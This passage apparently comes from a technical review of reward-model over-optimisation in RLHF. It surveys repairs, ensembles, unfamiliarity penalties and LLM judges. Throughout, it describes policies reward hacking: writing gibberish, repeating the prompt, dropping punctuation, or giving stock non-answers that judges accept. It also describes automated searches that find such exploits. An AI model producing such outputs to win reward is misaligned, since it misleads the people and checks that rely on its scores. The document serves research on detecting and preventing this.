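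The penalty doesn't depend on how the reward model scores unfinished text, so it is useful against ordinary failures, but its size has to match the scale of the scores. In the worked example, the one-point penalty is half a standard deviation, which is enough to matter between two similar answers but too small to matter for nonsense scored at +40. On ArmoRM, whose scores for the Wimbledon answers are within 0.06 points of each other, the same penalty would outweigh any difference between them. Replacing the score of an unfinished response with a fixed low value would work in both cases, as long as the value is below the scores of ordinary bad answers.

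### Library settings

Common training libraries handle the scale of scores differently, so the same reward model can have different effects in each.

| Library | Setting |
|---|---|
| TRL | PPO can subtract a fixed penalty from unfinished responses |
| Unsloth | GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation by default, with the batch's as an option |
| OpenRLHF | A flag turns on normalising when a reward model runs as a separate server |
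| NVIDIA NeMo RL | GRPO can map scores linearly from one range to another and cut off values outside it |

A single nonsensical score still removes most of the useful comparisons in its group under the default in Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*. The reward-model server example in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* includes the normalising flag, and a developer who leaves it out may get scores on a different scale without noticing.

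The linear mapping in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* is a form of clipping. With a source range of −10 to 10 and a target range of 0 to 1, the good answer in the worked example would get 0.75 and the nonsense would get 1. The developer has to choose the source range, which requires knowing how the reward model scores ordinary answers.

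## Can a reward model be trained to score strange responses sensibly?

Training a reward model can correct known errors, and often corrects similar ones too. Policies trained against repaired reward models usually take longer to degrade. But most repairs are narrow, and further training or searching tends to reveal different errors.

### Adding answers to other prompts

Ordinary preference data contain few irrelevant answers, so the simplest remedy is to add some. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses responses to other prompts in the same dataset, which requires no new annotation. The aim is to stop the reward model from ignoring the prompt. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of ordinary pairs, for example, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without using the prompt.

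One method gives each prompt four extra responses, taken from the preferred and rejected answers to two other prompts. This creates 14 new pairs. Eight of them pair one of the prompt's own answers with an irrelevant one, and the prompt's own answer is labelled as preferred even if annotators had rejected it. The other six contain two irrelevant answers and are labelled as ties.

For a reward model that outputs scores, the loss on a tie is

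−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 at a gap of 3 points. Ties therefore teach the reward model that a long, polished answer to the wrong question is no better than a short, plain one.

Liu and colleagues used a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better. They trained it on 700,000 ordinary comparisons, tested it on half of the new pairs, and kept only those where its probability was off by at least 0.2, about 1.7 million out of 4.9 million. Many of these were probably ties, because ordinary training doesn't teach a reward model to treat two useless answers as equal.

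Retraining with these pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain, from 51.5% to 65.6%, was in the category that includes the near misses from LLMBar. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8% after controlling for length, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

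Much of the benefit may come from removing the preference for long answers. When the team trained policies with DPO on the reward models' choices, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, which targets only length, reached 48.3%.

The paper includes a proof that the added pairs stop a reward model from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt, but the proof has a gap. A reward model could give every irrelevant answer 0 points and every relevant answer 10, plus a bonus if the relevant answer uses bold text. This model would fit all the new pairs. If annotators' preferred answers used bold text more often, it would fit the original pairs too, so training on this data wouldn't remove the bonus.

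Random mismatches are also easy to recognise. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to fool an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model by giving it answers to other prompts, and failed on all 128 prompts. Because every mismatched answer is fluent, the new pairs also contain no information about how to score gibberish.

### Training on corrupted text

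Developers can also damage good text on purpose and teach the reward model not to reward the damage. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, add typing errors, swap tokens or insert unrelated sentences, then add this penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, r(x, damaged) − r(x, original))².

The coefficient w sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero unless the damage raises the score.

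The tests used 100 prompts and a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. An automated search edited each rejected response for up to 512 rounds to try to raise its score above the preferred response's. The table shows how often the search succeeded using random typing errors, token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradients, and plausible word swaps suggested by another language model. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score.

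| Extra training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each kind of training works best against the kind of damage it uses and helps somewhat against the others. The combined version, which also includes small changes to token embeddings, does best overall. Plausible swaps still succeed almost every time, although the search needs an average of 83 edits instead of 49. The search is unusually thorough, so these rates overstate how easily an ordinary policy would find such errors.

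The combined training reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, an automated judge preferred the policy trained against the moderately hardened model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained against the ordinary model in 39.9%. The policy trained against the hardened model had also drifted less from the reference model.

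The penalty compares a damaged response only with its own original. It would apply if a reward model scored a scrambled essay above the intact one, but not if the model scored both equally. It also doesn't cover gibberish that didn't start out as a real answer.

### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin and colleagues train a policy to find responses that a reward model overrates. The policy earns a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores badly. The target's score must also exceed its average score for an ordinary policy's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy could learn to produce responses that both models score badly.

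They attacked three large reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the new response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B also judged the attacks.

| Reward model | Overrated responses | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
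|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training a policy for too long on the target's score succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, according to human judges. Such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

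Llama 405B disagreed with the human judges about gibberish inside long text. It may have missed the gibberish, or its verdict may have changed with the order of the responses, and a language model's verdict counted only if it was the same in both orders. Either way, an automated judge can badly underestimate this kind of failure.

The failures were mostly specific to one reward model. Some attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. This fits the earlier account of underspecification, and it means developers probably can't fix one reward model by training it on responses that another scores wrongly.

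### Retraining on the discovered errors

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these responses to the original comparisons as rejected examples, each paired with an ordinary response that scores above average. People don't label these pairs, because the attacks succeed so often that nearly all the automatic labels should be right. The researchers then train a new reward model from scratch, attack it and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

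A small number of examples can have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry loss produces larger gradients on pairs the model misranks. If the new reward model starts to repeat an old error and scores the worse response 3 points above the better one, the gradient on that pair is about 20 times as large as on a pair it ranks correctly by 3 points.

The repair was tested on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three large ones. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. Adding mismatched answers, as in *RRM*, also worked well, but training was less stable. In a simulated version of the experiment, the best gold reward rose only slightly. As with the sigmoid transformation, the main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer.

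RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, a gain of about one standard error for a benchmark of this size. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the improvement in policy training.

Two rounds of repair also triple the GPU time, from 224 hours to 672. Ordinary RLHF took 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round of repair requires another policy to find the errors and another reward model.

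In the simulated experiment, using more than about 1,000 examples lowered the final policy's quality. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. A third round of repair brought little further gain.

The method also misses any error that the two reward models share, because it searches for responses on which they disagree.

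*HARVE* (2026) describes a cheaper repair that needs no retraining. It uses a few pairs of good and exploitative responses to find directions in the hidden states that go with known exploits. It then removes those directions from the weights W of the last layer. For a single direction u of length 1, the new weights are

W′ = W − (W · u) u.

The score then no longer depends on how far a response's hidden state lies along the direction u. In tests on eight reward models, this worked better than fine-tuning and preserved general accuracy. But the method can only remove exploits for which someone has examples, and it also removes any useful information along that direction.

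### Preserving what the language model knows

A reward model starts as a language model trained on far more kinds of text than any preference dataset contains. Reward training can damage what the model learned from that text. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) attributes the damage to the new scoring layer. Because this layer starts with random weights, its gradients early in training change the hidden states in ways that have little to do with response quality.

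An experiment with only 8,000 comparisons supports this. A reward model trained by changing only the scoring layer, with its hidden states frozen, reached 68.8% accuracy on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test set, compared with 65.1% when the whole network was trained. With 400,000 comparisons, training the whole network was clearly better, reaching 73.4% compared with 66.4% for training only the scoring layer.

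Their remedy keeps the original next-token layer alongside the scoring layer, a design that BSPO later used for a different purpose. Both layers use the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss.

The text loss falls as the next-token layer gives the preferred responses a higher probability. The hidden states must therefore stay useful for predicting text while training adapts them for scoring. In most tests, α was only 0.01.

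The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B. They were trained on data from Unified-Feedback, and the other two test sets are outside the training distribution.

| Comparisons | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average of three models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
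| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Average of three models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains are largest on HHH-Alignment and when data are scarce. In a larger test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model built from the same starting model and data. Yang and colleagues didn't test models above 10 billion parameters.

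The effect on policies was larger. When Gemma 2B was trained using PPO and no KL penalty, the gold reward soon fell with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts and rated the one trained with the regularised reward model better 68% of the time and the other better 27% of the time. With reward models built on Mistral 7B, the figures were 73% and 21%.

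The published samples include a rare case of PPO leading to nonsense without anyone artificially substituting tokens. When asked how to fly a kite, a policy trained on the lowest of three reward models' scores wrote a few broken words and then repeated "pulsa palab" until the end. Another policy, trained on the average of the three scores, answered a question about the Eagles and then repeated "Selamat" with rows of symbols. The policy trained with the text loss answered both prompts normally. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each policy failed.

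The method is motivated by the idea of training a reward model against a policy that tries to exploit it. But the practical version drops the link between that policy's probabilities and the reward model's scores, so it doesn't guarantee protection against exploitation. The GRM reward models, which are named after this method, made some of the strangest errors in Christian and colleagues' one-word test. Later fine-tuning may have weakened the method's benefit, but a reward model can learn a lot about text and still give nonsensical scores.

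### Labelling the policy's latest answers

All these methods prepare the reward model before policy training begins. Iterated RLHF, which Wolf and colleagues tested, instead retrains it on comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Chaudhari and colleagues trace this practice to OpenAI's summarisation work and to a 2022 paper from Anthropic. It addresses the shortage of excellent answers in the training data as well as the problem of strange ones. The initial policy's answers are mostly mediocre, so the first reward model is trained on few examples like the high-scoring answers that the policy later writes.

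Collecting more comparisons of the initial policy's answers doesn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training fits the best approximation for the responses in the training data. The best approximation changes when the policy's responses change. In the exclamation-mark example, suppose people's true preferences follow a curve but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Even with unlimited data on answers with zero or one exclamation mark, the model would still give the wrong score to an answer with fifteen.

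Wolf and colleagues' gains from relabelling may come from newer answers or from more data. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the best method kept all of them, so by the fourth round the reward model had four times as much data as in the first. Keeping the dataset at a fixed size by sampling from every round worked much less well. Since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, quantity alone could explain much of the improvement.

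Relabelling has a clear advantage for nonsense because people can recognise gibberish at a glance. But the labels come late, because the policy has to start writing nonsense before anyone can label it. Annotation is also slow and expensive.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The reward model uses its own scores to sort the policy's new responses into good and bad, discards unclear cases and trains on the rest. This keeps its training data close to the policy's current style, but adds no outside information about quality. A nonsensical response with a score of +40 would count as a good example, so an update could strengthen the error.

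### Do repairs last?

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's results on a separate counselling benchmark eventually fell. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and many offered the patient two options or asked several questions at once.

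The team then built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the rejected reply showed at least one of 20 such habits and the preferred reply showed none. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against it, benchmark results again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. The new policy's bad habits were mostly different from those of the earlier policy.

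So the repair worked on the listed habits but didn't prevent over-optimisation. This may be partly because each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter on the original reward model, so any unlisted habit that the model overrated could end up among the preferred examples. Bukharin and colleagues' pairs carry a milder form of this risk, because their preferred responses only have to score above average.

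Baldo and colleagues get better results without changing the reward model, by penalising bad habits as they appear. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's responses and can add a new habit to a list. A second language model checks each response against the list, and the response loses half a point for every match. Late in training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without. Half a point is enough when the reward model's average score is about 1, but it would hardly affect a nonsensical response that scores +40.

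Repeated repair can still be worthwhile, even when it is incomplete. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) applies it to rubrics, the written criteria that a language model uses to mark answers. After the first repair, a new attack succeeded in 247 of 293 cases, and a second repair addressed those exploits. The honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 0.1% of the tasks before any repair and on 33% afterwards.

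Nobody seems to have tested whether a reward model repaired against gibberish would also handle new gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that a top-ranked 2025 reward model failed on gibberish, but they left training on such text to future work. A good test would retrain the reward model on gibberish made with one token substitution, then search for new high-scoring gibberish using a different substitution. Low scores for the old strings alone would prove little, since the reward model might only have learned to recognise their repeated fragments.

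## Can unfamiliar responses be detected and marked down?

Gibberish is fairly easy to detect, and a developer can lower its score without changing the reward model. The developer can train several reward models and lower the score where they disagree, or measure how far a response is from familiar text and lower the score accordingly. Both methods have reduced or delayed over-optimisation in experiments, but the first misses flaws that every reward model overrates, and the second misses flaws that are common in ordinary text. Both can also penalise an answer that is unusual because it is good.

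### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. They usually start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, but with different initial weights in the scoring layer and the data in a different order. Every model scores each response, and a rule combines the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for k models:

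mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: min(r₁, …, r_k)

mean with a penalty: r̄ − λ · variance of the k scores

Another version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, which makes λ easier to carry over to another reward model. If every score doubles, the mean and standard deviation double but the variance quadruples, so the λ for a variance penalty has to be halved.

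In the earlier example, a reward model gave 2 points for each exclamation mark at the end of a sentence. Suppose five reward models each learned a slightly different value, from 1.8 to 2.2 points. The table compares a cheerful answer with one mark per sentence, gibberish that only one model overrates, and an answer with 15 marks per sentence.

| | Cheerful answer | Gibberish | 15 exclamation marks |
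|---|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −3, −2, −1, 1, 20 | 27, 28.5, 30, 31.5, 33 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | −1.0 | 30.0 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | −3.0 | 27.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.9 | −5.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | −34.0 | 27.8 |

The mean ranks the gibberish above the cheerful answer because a single score of 20 outweighs four low ones. The other rules rank it well below. But every rule fails on the 15 exclamation marks, because all five models learned the same trend and extend it. Their scores spread out more, with a standard deviation of 2.1 instead of 0.14, but λ would have to exceed 14 to put the cheerful answer first. A penalty that strong would mark down ordinary answers over tiny disagreements.

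The score of −34 could cause a different problem in training, because under GRPO a low outlier removes most of the contrast between the other responses in its group. A developer who uses a variance penalty should therefore also set a lower limit on the combined score.

The minimum and median also need the reward models to share a zero point for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't give them. If one model's baseline is 10 points higher than another's, the minimum will nearly always be the second model's score, and the first model will have no influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

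η · (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))².

This pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero. The batch-wise penalty that Hong and colleagues tested constrains only the average over many pairs, so it would leave most differences between prompts in place.

### Why shared errors survive

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The error of the mean then has a standard deviation of

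σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

With five models and independent errors, this is 0.45σ. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.77σ, and even infinitely many models would only reduce it to 0.71σ.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the trained policy. As the number of reward models in the ensemble, n, grows, the policy's expected true quality approaches what it would be if the policy had been trained on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as a perfect reward model if that average matches true quality, but adding more models does not remove a bias that they share.

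The theorem doesn't show how many models are enough. The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. For scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, that is about five billion. The paper's experiments don't test ensembles.

### What the ensemble experiments found

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, ensembles of five small reward models, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments they randomly reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

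In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, gold reward never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty. It did fall with the mean when labels were noisy, as the gibberish example would suggest. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the gold reward model's scale.

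In PPO, using the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held back learning. With noisy labels, disagreement between the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses that the models disagreed about, as intended.

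Random label errors may be an unusually easy test, since they don't teach every model the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles in which each member came from a different one.

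Two models pretrained with different random seeds had similar accuracy on familiar data, but more than half the time they gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16. Their pretraining differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text.

Greater diversity improved the ensembles. For reward models with 3 billion parameters, the table shows how often best-of-N summaries beat those of the initial policy, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data.

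| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less than in the earlier study. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum did worse overall. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward still fell in some runs, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. A second judge, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more over-optimisation, which suggests that the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

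Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent because every member rewarded them. A policy trained to be helpful came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the preferred and rejected answers in the training data were lists. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the original text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

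Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same direction. They warn that randomly switching off parts of one network to imitate an ensemble may fail the same way.

In one of their examples, however, only one reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to an off-topic reply, so combining the scores corrected the error. Attacks on single reward models also transferred poorly to others in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, which suggests that an ensemble of models from different developers could reject a lot of gibberish. In the same work, disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for very unusual answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues searched for gibberish against one reward model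 at a time, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would have rejected it.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take five times as much computation to score a response as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three scoring layers on one shared network. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. It also needed only one pass over the training data, while each separate model got three. The drawback is that the layers share their hidden states, so if the network gives gibberish the same hidden state as a good answer, all three will score it like a good answer.

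*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to make a single one. This works because models fine-tuned from the same language model stay similar enough for the average to be a working network. In a simplified model of the method, a feature learned by a share p of the training runs keeps a fraction p of its influence under score averaging, but p² under weight averaging. A quirk learned by one run in five would therefore keep 20% of its influence if the scores were averaged and 4% if the weights were. Neither method would weaken a quirk that every run learned.

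In summarisation experiments, an automated judge preferred the policy trained with the averaged reward model to one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Quality still fell eventually, and averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline but didn't raise peak quality.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM, RRM and a third robust reward model on a bias that all three rewarded. The bias became more common during PPO with each model, and it increased fastest with WARM.

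### Measuring unfamiliarity with one reward model

A single reward model can also provide an estimate of uncertainty. If the hidden states are fixed, training the scoring layer is logistic regression, for which statistics has a standard formula. The uncertainty of a score is

√(hᵀ C h),

where h is the response's hidden state and C describes how uncertain each weight is, and how these uncertainties are related, after training. (To compare two responses, h is the difference between their hidden states.) The formula gives a large uncertainty to any response that changes a feature whose weight the training data left undetermined. Coherence was such a feature in an earlier example, so gibberish would get a large uncertainty even if its score were high. But the formula treats the hidden states as correct, so it can't detect gibberish that the network has already mapped close to a good answer.

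Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity inside the network instead. Their method, called caution, adapts a technique that rewards game-playing systems for exploring. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the hidden states of the reward model's tenth layer. It trains on up to 5,000 responses that the policy wrote to school maths problems, and these need no labels. The predictor should be accurate on similar text and inaccurate on unusual text. The unfamiliarity of a response is the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states:

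u(x, y) = ‖predicted(x, y) − actual(x, y)‖².

Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest r − λu, after normalising both terms. In the experiments, λ is a mixing weight from 0 (score alone) to 1 (familiarity alone), and values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small, old OpenAssistant model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the best N and at the largest N, 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

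| Test | Selection by | Best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Score | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Score | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

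On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's larger figure of 15.5% is the relative gain of caution's best result over the reward model's result at N = 512. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, so it predicted correctness poorly there.

The case study shows what the penalty detects. One problem asks for the difference between two people's laundry, which is 100 pounds. A long, methodical response that answered 50 ranked first out of 1,000 by score, but 996th after the penalty. In a second problem, the penalty moved a short, correct response from 976th to first. Of these two responses, only the correct one put its final answer after a row of hash signs, as the prompt had asked.

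Caution may therefore have detected the missing format rather than the arithmetic mistake. Yu and colleagues say that selecting by familiarity at least filters out badly formatted answers. A simple program that rejects answers without the hash signs might achieve some of the same gain.

Accuracy was higher when the predictor learned the reward model's own hidden states. At N = 512 and the same λ, caution reached 81.0%, compared with 74.9% when the predictor learned to copy a random network instead. The most accurate predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones but gave slightly lower best-of-N accuracy, probably because they also reproduced the hidden states of unusual text.

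These tests don't include gibberish or policy training. In best-of-N, the policy stays fixed, so it can't learn to exploit the predictor. A policy trained on r − λu could learn to produce text that scores high and also has predictable hidden states.

### Training a detector on artificial examples

A developer can also train a classifier to recognise unfamiliar text, but this requires examples of it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) have a large language model write them. To adapt a reward model, they add a second output layer that takes the same hidden state used to compute the score and computes the probability that the text is off-distribution. They train only this new layer on the examples, so the reward model's scores don't change.

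Their tests on classifiers for toxic and harmful text show how much the result depends on the kind of unfamiliar text. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar text and measured how much unfamiliar text it wrongly accepted. The last column is for a detector trained on real examples of the unfamiliar text, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Wrongly accepted, artificial examples | Wrongly accepted, real examples |
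|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Another set of toxic and harmless statements | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Responses about one kind of harm | Responses about other harms, first set | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Responses about one kind of harm | Responses about other harms, second set | 66.4% | 50.6% |

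Detection was perfect when the subject was completely different and poor when it was similar. By analogy, gibberish should be easy to detect this way, but a fluent answer to a closely related question should be hard.

### What do these methods cost?

The table compares each method with using a single reward model.

| Method | Extra training | Extra computation per response |
|---|---|---|
| Five fine-tuned reward models | Four more fine-tunings | Four more scores |
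| Five separately pretrained reward models | Four more pretrainings and fine-tunings | Four more scores |
| Three scoring layers on one network | Very little | Very little |
| Average of six models' weights | Five more fine-tunings | None |
| Caution | A predictor, trained on unlabelled responses | About as much as one more score |
| Detector on the reward model's hidden state | One layer, plus artificial examples | Very little |

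Pretraining each reward model separately gives the most diversity but is far too expensive for most developers. Combining public reward models built on different language models may be a cheaper substitute, after putting their scores on a common scale. However, many were trained on overlapping preference data, so they could still make the same errors.

### Unfamiliar answers can be good

RLHF is supposed to produce better answers than the policy wrote before, and some of these will be unlike anything in the training data, so marking down unfamiliar responses can penalise improvements. Suppose an ensemble of reward models gives an ordinary answer a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a novel answer a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives 1.8 and 1.5, so the ordinary answer ranks higher. But if the errors are independent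 and normally distributed with these standard deviations, there is about a 75% chance that the novel answer is better.

The argument for penalising unfamiliar responses is that optimisation selects the responses a reward model overrates most, so a high score on unfamiliar text is more likely to be an error than the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models suggests. How large the penalty should be depends on how many of the unfamiliar, high-scoring responses are bad, and a developer can find that out only by having people read some of them.

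The theory behind caution doesn't settle this question. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, but they assume that true quality depends only on familiar features. Under that assumption, novelty can never make an answer better, so penalising it does no harm.

Their experiments also favour familiar answers, because a maths problem has one correct solution and a response that resembles the policy's usual work is often right. For a poem or a research idea, the most typical response may be one of the dullest. On Coste and colleagues' broader set of instructions, conservative ensembles matched or beat single reward models at every strength of KL penalty, so there was no sign that their conservatism blocked improvement. But the policy was small, and it probably wrote few answers that were both excellent and unlike the training data.

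Detectors can also flag ordinary responses by mistake. Suppose one response in a thousand is nonsense, and a detector flags all the nonsense along with 5% of ordinary responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag about 51, 50 of them ordinary. In groups of eight, about a third would contain at least one wrongly flagged response. A stricter threshold could avoid most of these mistakes if the detector only has to catch gibberish, which is easy to separate from ordinary text, but not if it has to catch near misses.

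Conversely, a detector can miss a bad habit if the responses are familiar. In the helpfulness data, 8% of the answers were lists, so a detector would not flag any single list as unusual. The problem was that the policy wrote lists half the time, which is visible only across many responses.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by having people label the most unfamiliar responses and retraining the reward model on those labels. This is slower than an automatic penalty, but it doesn't treat every new kind of answer as a mistake.

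## Do other kinds of reward avoid the problem?

Programs that compare a final answer with a known correct one almost never give full marks to nonsense, but they only work where such an answer exists. The other common replacements for a scalar reward model are less safe. Most have bounded scores, but nonsense can still get the maximum score.

| Source of reward | Range | Can nonsense get full marks? |
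|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | Usually fixed, such as 0 or 1 | Yes, some judges accept a single punctuation mark |
| Rule-based checker | 0 or 1 | Almost never |
| Rubric marked by a language model | 0 to 1 | Yes, but it has to pass several criteria |
| Direct preference optimisation | No fixed limits | There are no marks to earn, but training can make unseen responses more likely |

### Language models as judges

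Developers use language models as judges even for questions with a known answer, because the same answer can be written in many ways. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and outputs yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed a flaw in this method when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct. The team then tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often various judges accepted them, next to the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers from the VerifyBench benchmark.

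| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Empty responses accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
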